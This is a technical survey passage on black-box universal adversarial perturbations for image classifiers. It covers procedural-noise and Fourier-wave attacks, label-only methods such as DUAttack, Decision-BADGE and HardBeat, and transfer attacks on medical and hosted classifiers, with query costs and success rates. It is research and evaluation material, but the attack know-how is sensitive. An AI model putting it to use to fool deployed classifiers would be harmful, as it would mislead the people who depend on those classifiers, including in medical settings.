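Before 2021, optimisation papers such as the one by Liu and colleagues searched for universal perturbations by repeatedly querying small sets of images. *Stochastic Zeroth-order Optimization via Variance Reduction method* (2018) applied a related method to MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Zeroth-Order Stochastic Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers for Nonconvex Nonsmooth Optimization* (2019) used 20 digits in batches of four and 30 CIFAR-10 photographs in batches of five, so each image was reused about every five or six steps.

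Newer papers have largely kept this design. In 2025, Rando and colleagues drew images at random with replacement, so the same image could be drawn again, and they queried every image again for each full-gradient estimate. In 2026, *New Insight of Variance reduce in Zero-Order Hard-Thresholding* still compares universal attacks on ten CIFAR-10 images from one class at a time (ships, birds or dogs).

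These tests are suitable for comparing optimisation methods on a fixed sum of losses. But they provide little evidence about an attacker who has to keep moving to new images, because a method can do well by returning to the same ten photographs thousands of times. As of December 2026, no one seems to have repeated the one-query and two-query experiments on the original networks or vision transformers.

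## Can the search be confined to simple patterns with few parameters?

Repeating a small patch across the image cuts the search for a universal perturbation from about 150,000 values to 3,072. An attacker can cut it much further by trying only textures generated by a short formula. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González, 2018) does this with two kinds of texture with four parameters each.

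Both are procedural noise, which computer-graphics artists use to add natural-looking detail to films and games. Co and colleagues chose it because it resembles the universal perturbations that white-box attacks produce, especially the edge-like patterns of Khrulkov and Oseledets. The attack needs no access to a model's weights, but the choice of noise draws on earlier white-box research.

### Drawing a texture from four numbers

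To make Perlin noise, the attacker lays a grid over the image and gives every grid point an arrow of length 1 with a random direction. For each pixel, the attacker takes the four surrounding grid points and computes the dot product of each arrow with the pixel's offset from that point. A smooth blend of the four results gives the noise value $p$. The attacker then adds finer copies of the noise and passes the sum through a sine:

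$$S(x,y)=\sum_{n=1}^{\Omega}p\!\left(\frac{2^{n-1}x}{\lambda_x},\frac{2^{n-1}y}{\lambda_y}\right)\qquad\qquad G(x,y)=\sin\big(2\pi\phi\,S(x,y)\big)$$

The parameters $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_y$ set the width and height of the grid squares, $\Omega$ is the number of copies (from one to four), and $\phi$ controls how many bands the sine produces.

Suppose a pixel lies at the centre of a grid square and the four dot products are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. At the centre the blend is a plain average, so $p$ is 0.25. If the noise rises from 0 to 0.25 across part of the image and $\phi$ is 20, the sine completes five cycles, producing five light and five dark bands. If $\phi$ is 1, it completes only a quarter of a cycle.

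Gabor noise is a scatter of small striped blobs. Each blob is a wave that fades out with distance from its centre:

$$g(x,y)=e^{-\pi\sigma^2(x^2+y^2)}\cos\!\Big[\frac{2\pi}{\lambda}(x\cos\omega+y\sin\omega)\Big]$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the size of the blob, $\lambda$ the spacing of its stripes and $\omega$ their direction. The fourth parameter, $\xi$, is the number of directions the attacker mixes. With one direction, the stripes all run the same way, and with twelve, the texture looks much the same from every angle.

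### How well random settings work

Co and colleagues drew 1,000 random settings for each texture, limited the resulting perturbations to 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, and added each perturbation to the same 5,000 ImageNet photographs. For comparison, they made 10,000 random noise patterns that changed every pixel value by the full 16. The table gives Inception-v3's error against the true label, in per cent.

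| Pattern | Worst | Median | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 26.0 | 27.0 | 27.9 |
| Gabor noise | 24.7 | 49.1 | 61.8 |
| Perlin noise | 26.4 | 57.7 | 73.2 |

Inception-v3 misclassified 22.3% of these photographs without any perturbation. Random noise raised that error rate by about five percentage points, and the median Perlin pattern raised it by about 35, to 57.7%. The median pattern must therefore have changed the label of at least 46% of the images the model had classified correctly, and the best Perlin pattern at least 66%. A typical Perlin pattern may fall just short of fooling the model on most images, but an attacker can generate one without querying the model.

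The best Perlin pattern for Inception-v3 also worked on four other networks, though not equally well.

| Network | Error without attack | Error with the pattern | Least share of correct images lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 29.4% | 86.7% | 81% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 77.4% | 70% |
| Inception-v3 | 22.3% | 73.2% | 66% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 20.1% | 58.2% | 48% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | 20.1% | 45.9% | 32% |

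The adversarially trained network was more vulnerable to Perlin patterns with broad bands than to those with narrow ones, while narrow bands tended to work better on the other four networks. The adversarially trained network had been trained on gradient-based attacks, which Co and colleagues suspect produced mostly fine patterns.

### Bayesian optimisation

With only four parameters, the attacker can afford to learn which settings work. Bayesian optimisation is a method for problems in which each trial is expensive:

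1. Test a few settings and record the error each one causes on a set of images.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the results. This is a statistical model that assumes similar settings have similar effects, and gives a predicted error and an uncertainty for every untested setting.
3. Choose the setting with the highest expected improvement over the best result so far.
4. Test it on all the images, add the result and return to step 2.

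If the model predicts an error of $m$ with a standard deviation of $s$, and the best error so far is $b$, the expected improvement is

$$s\,\big[z\,\Phi(z)+\varphi(z)\big],\qquad z=\frac{m-b}{s}$$

where $\varphi$ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left of $z$. Suppose the best error so far is 70%. One setting, close to others already tested, has a predicted error of 69% with a standard deviation of 1. Another, in an unexplored region, has a prediction of 65% with a standard deviation of 8. The expected improvement is 0.08 points for the first setting and 1.3 points for the second, so the attacker tests the second even though its prediction is lower.

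Co and colleagues allowed 1,000 evaluations and call each one a query. But each evaluation covers the whole image set, so with 50 to 500 images the limit is 50,000 to 500,000 queries. The search settled within 100 evaluations. The table shows the number of queries used by that point and the resulting error on Inception-v3, on the images used in the search and on the 5,000 held-out photographs.

| Images in the search | Queries for 100 evaluations | Perlin, search images | Perlin, held-out | Gabor, held-out |
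|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,000 | 78.0% | 71.4% | 57.6% |
| 125 | 12,500 | 77.6% | 70.2% | 58.0% |
| 250 | 25,000 | 71.6% | 71.2% | 58.4% |
| 500 | 50,000 | 75.0% | 72.9% | 62.4% |

Fifty images were almost as useful as 500 for choosing a pattern. The attacker can't fit a pattern with so few parameters to the quirks of particular images, so most of the drop in error rate on held-out images is probably due to luck in the selection. An error rate measured on 50 images has a standard error of about six percentage points, so the pattern with the highest measured rate is likely to be one that happened to suit those 50.

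At Clarifai's old price, 5,000 queries would cost $12. The resulting pattern fools Inception-v3 on at least 63% of the images it had classified correctly, so the search breaks even with Square Attack after about 40 images. Square Attack's figures come from a slightly smaller perturbation budget of 0.05, or about 13 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

Most of the attack's strength comes from the family of textures rather than the optimiser. About one random Perlin pattern in fifty reached a held-out error of 70.2% or more, so a set of 50 to 100 random settings would probably include one this good. L-BFGS, a standard method that follows estimated gradients, reached 69.7% to 71.5%.

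### Labels are enough, and scores would add little

The universal attack counts misclassified images, so it needs only the predicted labels. It is evidence that an attacker can find universal perturbations from outputs alone, but not that confidence scores help find them.

Confidence scores would give the attacker a finer measure than the error rate. With 50 images, the error rate can change only in steps of two percentage points, so two patterns that fool the same number of images look equally good. The average margin would show which one had brought the remaining images closer to a change of label. Scores might reduce the number of evaluations needed, but they are unlikely to lead to a much better pattern, because the search already ends within about three percentage points of the best of 1,000 random settings.

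Scores matter more when the attacker has a single image, since the label then shows only success or failure. Co and colleagues used scores in a per-image version of the Perlin attack, which succeeded on 91.6% of correctly classified images with an average of 7.0 queries and a limit of 100. Random settings, which need only labels, had the same success rate but took an expected 36.3 queries. Because the score-based attack needs so few queries, a universal search of 5,000 queries matches its total only after about 1,100 images.

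### The single Fourier attack

Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, reduced the search to two whole numbers. Their perturbation is a single wave that covers the whole image. Apart from a scaling factor, its value at row $u$ and column $v$ of an $N$ by $N$ image is

$$\delta(u,v)=\varepsilon\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi(iu+jv)}{N}+\frac{\pi}{4}\Big)$$

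in all three colours. The attacker chooses only $i$ and $j$, the number of cycles down and across the image. On a 224 by 224 image, for example, $i=16$ and $j=0$ give horizontal stripes that repeat every 14 pixels.

The choice of waves follows from how convolution works. Because a convolutional layer applies the same filter everywhere, it turns a wave into a weighted sum of shifted copies of that wave. This sum is another wave of the same frequency, so the layer can only change the wave's strength and shift it sideways.

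Suppose a filter doubles each value and subtracts its two neighbours. It multiplies a wave with a period of two pixels by 4, and a wave with a period of 16 pixels by 0.15. After three such layers, the factors are 64 and 0.0035. Because the factors multiply from layer to layer, a deep stack can be extremely sensitive to a few frequencies and barely respond to the rest.

Tsuzuku and Sato proved that a stack of such layers is most sensitive to a single wave, whose strength can differ between colour channels. The proof leaves out the nonlinear steps between layers and assumes that the image wraps around at its edges. If a layer skips positions, as many do to shrink the image, the stack can be most sensitive to a mix of several waves.

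To find the wave, the attacker adds each candidate in turn to a batch of images and counts how many labels change. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pairs of $i$ and $j$, so trying them all on 100 images would take about five million queries. But similar frequencies have similar effects, so the attacker could test every eighth value of $i$ and $j$, which would take only 78,400. Tsuzuku and Sato suggest Bayesian optimisation for this search but didn't run it.

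For ImageNet, they used the same wave on all four networks, choosing the one with the highest average fooling rate. The results below are fooling rates, not error rates.

| Perturbation and L-infinity budget | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, 10 | 8.2% | 8.5% | 11.5% | 9.5% |
| Single wave, 10 | 34.6% | 38.7% | 49.7% | 36.8% |
| Ready-made universal perturbation, 10 | 45.5% | 49.7% | 64.8% | 56.0% |
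| Single wave, 20 | 62.3% | 68.5% | 76.3% | 63.5% |

At the usual budget of 10, the wave fooled each network on no more than half of the images. The ready-made perturbations did better, but their fooling rates were well below the 78% to 94% of the original white-box tests because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had computed them on other networks.

Convolution seems to cause the sensitivity to particular frequencies. Tsuzuku and Sato ran the same test on a network with two ordinary hidden layers and no convolution, and in most cases found no frequencies that it was especially sensitive to. Some convolutional networks were also hard to fool. On MNIST, the wave fooled three of four networks on less than 1% of images, even with a budget of 30. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it fooled all four on 72% to 96% of images with a budget of 10.

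### The price of a small family

An attacker who searches only Perlin patterns will miss any other perturbation that works, so extra queries soon stop helping much. When Co and colleagues raised the limit for the per-image attack from 100 queries to 1,000, its success rate rose only from 91.6% to 92.8%. With the same perturbation budget, Bandits succeeded 36.7% of the time with 100 queries, 73.6% with 1,000, and 96.9% with 10,000. Bandits searches a much larger space, which slowed it at first but let it overtake the Perlin attack.

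The universal Perlin pattern is weaker than the best recent white-box method, which fools VGG-19 on 97.8% of images with a budget of 10. The Perlin pattern used a budget of 16 and left VGG-19 with an error rate of 86.7%, which includes images the model already misclassified. *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* (2021) reports stronger results with Simplex and Worley noise than with Perlin noise, so part of the gap comes from the choice of formula.

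Making the network predict a chosen class is harder still. For about 80% of the Perlin patterns, the most common wrong label covered at most 10% of images. The main exception on Inception-v3 was a Gabor pattern that made the network label 37.8% of the images it misclassified, or about 23% of all images, as "window screen". An attacker can't target an arbitrary class, only one that happens to look like the texture. By contrast, *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), which optimises universal perturbations on a substitute model, reports targeted success of up to 85% on ImageNet.

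The same trade-off appears in attacks on satellite images. Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, describe an earlier black-box attack that drew clouds with Perlin noise but couldn't make the model predict a chosen class. Their own attack also starts with Perlin fog, but then uses the model's gradients to adjust the whole fog map. It reaches targeted success rates of 97.67% and 99.93% on two sets of images. The improvement requires white-box access and a separate fog map for each image.

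### Vision transformers and vision-language models

Co and colleagues designed their attacks around convolutional networks, as did Tsuzuku and Sato. As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a test of a four-parameter universal attack on a vision transformer, so the evidence on transformers is indirect.

Theory gives some reason to expect vision transformers to differ. Their first step is also a convolution, but it moves a whole patch at a time. Under Tsuzuku and Sato's result for layers that skip positions, the most sensitive pattern for patches of 16 by 16 pixels could be a mixture of up to 256 waves, which a search over single waves would miss. The attention layers that follow aren't convolutions.

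Measurements with single waves give conflicting results. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) added one wave at a time to 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a test introduced by *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019). The median error over all waves was 40.4% for ResNet-50, 16.4% for BiT, a large convolutional network, and 7.6% for the transformer ViT-L/16. BiT's low figure suggests that architecture isn't the whole explanation, and the paper also credits larger training sets and wider networks. The figures for BiT and ViT-L/16 are odd because they are lower than the errors the same paper gives for unaltered photographs, which are 21% and 17%.

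Later work found that some models are especially sensitive to waves of certain sizes. In *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022), an ordinary ViT-B was highly sensitive to fine waves, and a change in its training reduced this sensitivity. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) found that Inception-v3 was more sensitive to coarse waves and a vision transformer to medium and fine ones. A texture tuned to Inception-v3 might therefore not suit a transformer, even if another texture from the same family would work. The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) concludes that transformers withstand local texture noise better than convolutional networks, but are especially vulnerable to changes of phase, which shift the waves already present in an image. Neither Perlin noise nor an added wave is designed to shift those existing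 waves.

Structured patterns do fool current models when the attacker has more freedom. In *Frame the adversary*, Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026) shape perturbations with Gabor waves and report high success across architectures, including on robust models. However, their attack uses gradients, makes a new perturbation for each image and leaves every pixel free to change, so it doesn't test patterns with few parameters.

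Searches that use only a model's outputs also work on vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. In *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) changed a few frequencies at a time in an image and kept the version that moved the model's answer furthest. This altered captions and judgements of whether a picture was real on five models from the Qwen and BLIP families. They ran a separate search for each image, so their results don't show whether one setting would work on many. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) come closer to the four-parameter idea by using a genetic algorithm to choose the settings of a formula that draws wrinkles.

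## How much do scores add over labels or a substitute model?

Co and colleagues' universal search needs only predicted labels, but it searches over just four numbers. Confidence scores ought to be more useful when every pixel value can change independently, because the search then needs much more information. An attacker without scores can still count how many labels change over a set of images, or compute the perturbation on a substitute model and add it to the target's inputs without searching on the target.

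### Turning labels into a graded signal

Over many images, the share of labels a perturbation changes is a graded measure, though a coarse one. Suppose four images have margins of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 logits. A perturbation changes one label if it lowers every margin by 0.2, two if it lowers them by 0.4, and three if it lowers them by 0.7.

Lowering the margins by 0.5 instead of 0.4 changes no further label, so only an attacker with scores can see the improvement.

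A rough model shows how much this matters. Suppose the attacker compares two perturbations on the same $n$ images. The difference in margin varies between images with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and its average $\mu$ is much smaller. If the attacker can read the margins, the standard error of the estimate of $\mu$ is $\tau/\sqrt n$. A label changes only if the image's margin crosses zero. If a share $f\tau$ of images have margins between 0 and $\tau$, the share of fooled images rises by about $f\mu$, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{0.8f\tau/n}$. To get the same ratio of effect to error, the label-only attacker needs more images by a factor of

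$$\frac{n_{\text{labels}}}{n_{\text{scores}}}\approx\frac{0.8}{f\tau}$$

If 2% of images lie that close to the boundary, the factor is 40. If the attacker takes trial steps ten times as large, so that about 20% of images are within reach, the factor falls to 4. Labels are therefore most useful with large trial steps, though the curvature of the loss makes the comparison less reliable as the steps grow.

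### Measuring the distance to a changed label

Hogan and Kailkhura (2018), in *Universal Decision-Based Black-Box Perturbations*, get a graded number from labels by searching for a direction instead of a perturbation of fixed size. For each direction $\theta$, the attacker measures how long a perturbation along it must be:

1. Add a perturbation along $\theta$ to every image and query them all.
2. Lengthen or shorten it by 1% at a time until the share of fooled images crosses a chosen level.
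3. Narrow down the crossing point by repeatedly halving the interval. This gives the required length $h(\theta)$.
4. Measure $h$ again for a slightly different direction $\theta+\beta u$, where $u$ is random.
5. Use the difference to move $\theta$ towards directions that need a shorter perturbation:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\frac{h(\theta+\beta u)-h(\theta)}{\beta}\,u$$

Hogan and Kailkhura first tried to minimise the length a perturbation needs to fool the model on every image, but this was difficult. Suppose three images need lengths of 2, 3 and 9 along one direction, and 1.8, 2.9 and 9 along another. The second direction is better for two images, but the length that fools all three is still 9. One solution is to require success on only some of the images. If two of the three are enough, the lengths are 3 and 2.9, so the attacker can see the improvement. Their other solution is to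 measure the length for each image separately and minimise a norm of these lengths. In this example, the L2 norm falls from 9.70 to 9.63.

The tests of both versions used a small CIFAR-10 network with 82.5% accuracy and 1,000 random images. The reported fooling rates were very high with small perturbations and reached 100% with larger ones. A perturbation that pushed every image into a single class would fool only about 90%, because about a tenth of the images would already be in that class.

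Hogan and Kailkhura give no query count and don't say whether the search used any of the 1,000 test images, so the experiment is weak evidence of universality. The distance measurements also require many queries. With 100 images and ten trial lengths per measurement, each update would take 2,000.

### DUAttack: diagonal stripes

*Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) adapts SimBA to use labels instead of scores. Each trial of its attack, DUAttack, changes a diagonal line of pixels in one colour, with one pixel in every column. The line starts at a random position and wraps around at the edge of the image.

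The attacker adds this line to the current perturbation in one trial and subtracts it in another. Both trials also include a running total of earlier changes, multiplied by 0.9, so that later steps don't undo earlier ones. The attacker scales both perturbations to the allowed L2 norm, queries all the images with each, and keeps the one that changes more labels. The finished perturbation has diagonal stripes, which Wu and colleagues chose because the early layers of convolutional networks respond strongly to them.

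The ImageNet attack used 500 images and 1,000 iterations, or about a million queries. The perturbations had an L2 norm of roughly 3,900 to 4,000 on the 0-to-255 scale, and the test used 10,000 other images. The next table gives the success rate on images that each network had classified correctly. The last column shows how well the perturbation found on VGG-16 worked on the other networks.

| Target | Search on the target itself | Perturbation found on VGG-16 |
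|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| VGG-19 | 65.1% | 68.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 40.9% | 43.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 32.8% | 38.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 34.6% | 36.7% |

The perturbation found on VGG-16, which is easier to fool, did better on each of the other four networks than one found with a million label queries to that network. One likely reason is that few labels change early in a search on a resistant network, so most comparisons give little guidance.

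Wu and colleagues also compared DUAttack with two white-box methods on VGG-16, giving each 500 images. The 2016 algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reached 57.8% at about the same L2 norm, and singular vectors reached 56.4% at a slightly larger one. These results are more informative about the older methods' need for images than about the value of labels. The 2016 algorithm did far better with 10,000 images and a smaller perturbation, and the 2021 method of Zhang and colleagues did better still with only 64 images and an L2 norm of at most 3,880.

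With 32 images, far fewer than ImageNet's 1,000 classes, DUAttack still fooled VGG-16 on more than half of the test images.

The choice of directions also matters. On an MNIST classifier hosted by Microsoft's Azure service, the diagonal lines reached 83.1% with 500 images and 500 iterations, or about 500,000 queries. CMA-ES, the optimiser in the one-query attack, reached 68.4% and random directions reached 44.9%, both with slightly larger perturbations.

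### Estimating a gradient from batch accuracy

Yu, Jeon and Hwang (2023), in *Decision-BADGE*, use the share of correctly classified images in a batch as the loss and estimate its gradient with SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation). SPSA resembles the NES attack, but each entry of the random direction $u$ is either 1 or −1. If $A(\delta)$ is the model's accuracy on the batch with perturbation $\delta$, the estimate is, apart from a scaling factor,

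$$\hat g=\frac{A(\delta-su)-A(\delta+su)}{2s}\,u$$

where $s$ is the size of the trial step. Suppose a batch has 256 images, and the model classifies 146 correctly with $\delta-su$ and 140 with $\delta+su$. The difference is six images, or 2.3 percentage points, so the attacker moves $\delta$ along $u$. If the counts are equal, the batch gives no guidance for that direction. An Adam-style rule sets the size of each update, and the attacker then brings the perturbation back within the budget.

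Yu and colleagues built their perturbations from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and tested them on separate images, with an L-infinity budget of 10. They gave DUAttack the same number of queries. The table gives the percentage of labels that changed.

| Network | Random noise | White-box, 2016 algorithm | DUAttack | Decision-BADGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10.5 | 74.0 | 85.1 | 85.9 |
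| VGG-19 | 10.1 | 29.4 | 59.6 | 63.5 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 24.1 | 71.5 | 82.5 | 88.1 |
| ViT-T | 7.0 | 48.3 | 36.2 | 57.7 |
| Swin-T | 11.0 | 30.9 | 42.7 | 65.7 |

The last two networks are transformers, so this is direct evidence that an attacker can find universal perturbations for transformers from outputs alone. However, both were weak classifiers, with 62.5% and 77.6% accuracy on clean images, compared with 95.5% for the ResNet-18. Yu and colleagues describe their success rates as "white-box level", but their white-box baseline was seven years old and performed unusually badly on VGG-19.

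Each perturbation took about 80 million queries, or about 1,600 per training image, because it took about 156,000 updates and each update queried the model twice for each of 256 images. At Clarifai's old price, these queries would cost about $192,000, and at ten queries a second they would take three months. The two-query attack on ResNet-50, which used scores, took a thousandth as many queries. Yu and colleagues leave reducing the number of queries to future work, so their total doesn't show how many queries an attack using labels needs.

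Much of the total comes from the batch size. A test on ResNet-18 varied the number of images per batch while keeping the number of updates at about 200,000.

| Images per batch | Total queries | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 million | 21.0% |
| 32 | 12.8 million | 83.4% |
| 64 | 25.6 million | 87.0% |
| 128 | 51 million | 86.0% |
| 256 | 102 million | 87.7% |
| 512 | 205 million | 87.4% |

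With one image per batch, most pairs of queries return the same label twice, and the perturbation is only about ten points better than random noise. A batch of 64 does almost as well as the default of 256 with a quarter of the queries. But the test doesn't show that batches are more efficient than single images, because the single-image search made only 1/32 as many queries as the search with the next smallest batch.

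Labels can also fail in targeted attacks. Yu and colleagues aimed a perturbation at each of the ten classes on five convolutional networks, and on average put 70% to 89% of images in the target class. Four of the fifty attempts ended at about 10%, the share expected without an attack. In those searches, the number of images in the target class may not have changed, so the attacker couldn't tell which changes to the perturbation helped. The target class's score might still have shown this.

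### A direct test of scores against labels

Yu and colleagues also ran their attack on ResNet-18 with scores. The best score-based version, which used cross-entropy, changed 88.2% of labels, compared with 87.2% for the best label-only version, which used batch accuracy. Scores added one percentage point when the search method was otherwise the same.

The searches behind that result were long enough to make up for a poor signal. The result is also close to a natural limit, since a perturbation that sends every CIFAR-10 image to one class changes about 90% of the labels. An attack that reached 80% success with a tenth of the queries would be far more useful in practice, but we can't tell from the final success rates whether scores make that possible.

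### Universal patches

A patch attack changes only a small part of the image. The attacker can give those pixels any colours, so the patch is plainly visible and an L-infinity budget doesn't apply. Success rates for patches therefore can't be compared with those for faint perturbations of the whole image.

Tao, An and colleagues (2023), in *Hard-label Black-box Universal Adversarial Patch Attack*, cite earlier attacks that find universal patches from scores. Their own attack, HardBeat, needs only labels. It is also universal in a narrower sense, because each patch has to move images from one particular class to another, such as from "cat" to "dog". The attacker starts with about 100 images of the first class and does the following:

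1. Try random positions and patterns on the images, and later concentrate on positions near the best one. Most of the colour values in these patterns are at the extremes, which works better than drawing them evenly.
2. Fix the position. Start each round from the current patch, one of the four best patches so far, or a mixture of a good patch and a similar one.
3. Add several small random changes to the patch and query each version on each image. Record 1 if the label is the target and −1 otherwise.
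4. Estimate a direction for each image, average the directions and update the patch.

For image $i$ and $b$ random changes $h_j$, the estimated direction is

$$d_i=\frac1b\sum_{j=1}^{b}(y_{ij}-\bar y_i)\,h_j$$

where $y_{ij}$ is the recorded 1 or −1 and $\bar y_i$ is its average for that image. If all the results for an image are the same, this would be zero, so the attacker uses the average change multiplied by 1 or −1 instead.

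The directions for different images can cancel out. HardBeat gives more weight to images that reach the target more often than in the previous round, and less to images that every version already fools. On one pair, "cat" to "dog", this raised the success rate from 20.9% to 80.1%.

Tao and colleagues allowed 50,000 queries, or 25,000 for traffic signs, and used a 7-by-7-pixel patch that covered 4.79% of the image. They tested the patches on the whole test set.

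| Images and network | Class pairs tried | Pairs above 50% success | Pairs above 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90 | 25 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 90 | 26 | 12 |
| House numbers, ResNet-18 | 90 | 34 | 4 |
| House numbers, ResNet-34 | 90 | 33 | 3 |
| STL-10 photographs, GoogLeNet | 90 | 35 | 12 |
| STL-10 photographs, DenseNet-121 | 90 | 21 | 3 |
| Traffic signs, MobileNet-v2 | 200 | 38 | 8 |
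| Traffic signs, ResNet-50 | 200 | 49 | 20 |

Most pairs stayed below 50%. The lack of scores only partly explains this, since Tao and colleagues report that white-box attacks also had limited success on pairs where HardBeat failed almost completely. Patch size also matters. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, a 3-by-3-pixel patch passed 50% on only five pairs.

HardBeat also worked on house-number classifiers that the researchers trained with Azure and Clarifai. With ten images and 240 queries per patch, it averaged 74% over ten class pairs on each service. At the old Clarifai price, 240 queries would cost 58 cents. All ten Clarifai patches targeted the digit 3 or 4, so the Clarifai average may not hold for other digits.

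Tao and colleagues compared HardBeat with three score-based attacks, which they call "soft-label", but gave these attacks only labels. HardBeat's better results therefore don't show that labels are as good as scores.

### Perturbations from a substitute

A transfer attack works only if the substitute and the target respond to the same patterns, and architecture makes a large difference. Yu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 perturbations had success rates above 40% when transferred between convolutional networks. The rates averaged 10.9% between convolutional networks and transformers, about the same as random noise.

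The attacker may not need photographs. Zhang and colleagues (2021) built perturbations from artificial jigsaw images made of smooth coloured pieces of varying sizes. On five networks whose weights they had, the average fooling rate was 84.1% with jigsaws, 61.4% with random noise and 62.1% with plain single-colour images. Jigsaws may work better because, like natural photographs, they combine smooth areas with detail at several scales.

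The perturbation made for VGG-16 with jigsaw images also fooled other networks at the usual L-infinity budget of 10. Zhang and colleagues made a second version by randomly resizing the perturbation during the search, which kept it from overfitting to one image size.

| Target | Fixed size | Random resizing |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (white-box) | 89.5% | 86.2% |
| VGG-19 | 76.8% | 77.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 44.1% | 49.3% |
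| ResNet-152 | 38.4% | 44.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 49.0% | 57.0% |

Resizing lowered the fooling rate on VGG-16 but raised it on all the other networks. Only the search for the perturbation was "data-free", because VGG-16 and the target networks were all trained on ImageNet. An attacker facing a private classifier may not have a public model trained on data so similar to the classifier's.

A later method, *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025), cuts samples from the perturbation itself and uses them as training images. The perturbation contains recognisable patterns, so these samples are more varied than noise. The attacker also gives more weight to samples that the current perturbation affects least. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* uses CLIP, a public model that matches images with text, as the substitute for a target that does a different task.

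Some patterns need no substitute model either. Zhang and colleagues added a checkerboard to ImageNet photographs, using an L-infinity budget of 0.1, or about 25 on the 0-to-255 scale. Accuracy fell to an average of 25.3% across eight networks, ranging from 2.3% on MobileNet-v2 to 50.5% on SENet. Uniform noise left average accuracy at 67.3%. With this large a budget, any attack that uses queries should at least lower accuracy more than a checkerboard does.

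Transfer isn't always more effective than querying, though. Wu and colleagues computed a universal perturbation on a small convolutional network and added it to inputs for the MNIST classifier on Azure. This perturbation fooled the classifier 56.2% of the time, compared with 83.1% for the one they found by querying the classifier, even though the transferred perturbation's L2 norm was 50% larger.

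### Natural images against medical classifiers

In *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022) used substitute images instead of a substitute model. They used 100,000 ordinary photographs from ImageNet to attack classifiers for skin photographs, retinal scans and chest X-rays. This was a white-box attack, not a transfer attack, because they had the classifiers' weights.

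The idea works because developers often train medical image classifiers on ImageNet first. Later training on medical images changes the network relatively little, so it still responds to many of the same patterns. On Inception-v3, the untargeted perturbations fooled the skin classifier on about 80% of images, the retinal classifier on about 60% and the chest classifier on about 50%.

The chest result arose because the network classified about 80% of the natural photographs as "pneumonia", which meant the search gained most by pushing images towards "normal". With balanced classes, that again limits the fooling rate to about 50%.

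When Minagi and colleagues instead trained Inception-v3 from scratch on medical images, natural photographs became less useful for making perturbations. With twice the previous budget, perturbations made from them fooled the skin classifier on 50.0% of images, compared with 92.7% for perturbations made from medical images. On retinal scans, both kinds fooled the classifier on about 75% of images.

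Their targeted results help separate the value of gradients from that of suitable images. Koga and Takemoto used retinal scans but had only scores, and their perturbations aimed at "normal retina" did no better than random noise. Minagi and colleagues put 92% to 100% of scans in that class using ordinary photographs and full gradients, on the same three architectures and with the same budget. They also used far more images, but if the images were the main obstacle, a larger set of ordinary photographs would seem a poor substitute for retinal scans.

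Minagi and colleagues suggest that score-based attackers could use natural images too, but they didn't test this. Doing so would help an attacker limited to one or two queries per image.

### Combining substitutes with queries

An attacker with both a substitute and queries can use one to narrow the search for the other. SMPack, a method from 2025, combines several transferred universal perturbations with queries to the target. In a simple hybrid of this kind, the attacker computes $K$ perturbations on substitutes and searches only for their weights:

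$$\delta=\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K}a_k\,\delta_k\Big)$$

With ten perturbations, the attacker chooses ten numbers instead of 150,528. Testing 100 combinations on 100 images would take 10,000 queries. The search can only find combinations of those ten perturbations, so the substitutes still have to share some weaknesses with the target. Labels may be enough for such a small search, as they are for Perlin noise.

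### Vision-language, speech and text models

Universal attacks published in 2026 on vision-language models also train their perturbations on substitute models. Their success is evidence that perturbations transfer to the target, but it doesn't show that scores alone are enough to find them. As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a universal attack on a vision-language model that uses only the target's scores.

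Researchers have also made universal perturbations for speech and text models, but the best-known attacks use gradients. No one seems to have run score-only experiments like Koga and Takemoto's on either kind of classifier. Their search could in principle work on sound, where the attacker can add the same small waveform to many recordings. Text is harder because words have no equivalent of a slight change in pixel value.

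### The three routes on one network

The best available comparison is on ResNet-50 with ImageNet, where several of these attacks have results. In the table, "queries" means queries to ResNet-50 while building the perturbation.

| Attack | Access to ResNet-50 | Images used | Queries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2021 method | Weights | 64 | Not applicable | 91.8% |
| Two-query attack | Scores | 40,000 | 80,000 | 71.5% |
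| One-query attack | Scores | 40,000 | 40,000 | 67.5% |
| DUAttack | Labels | 500 | About 1 million | 40.9% |
| Jigsaw perturbation from VGG-16 | None | 0 | 0 | 49.3% |
| Perlin pattern chosen on Inception-v3 | None | 5,000 | 0 | At least 70% |

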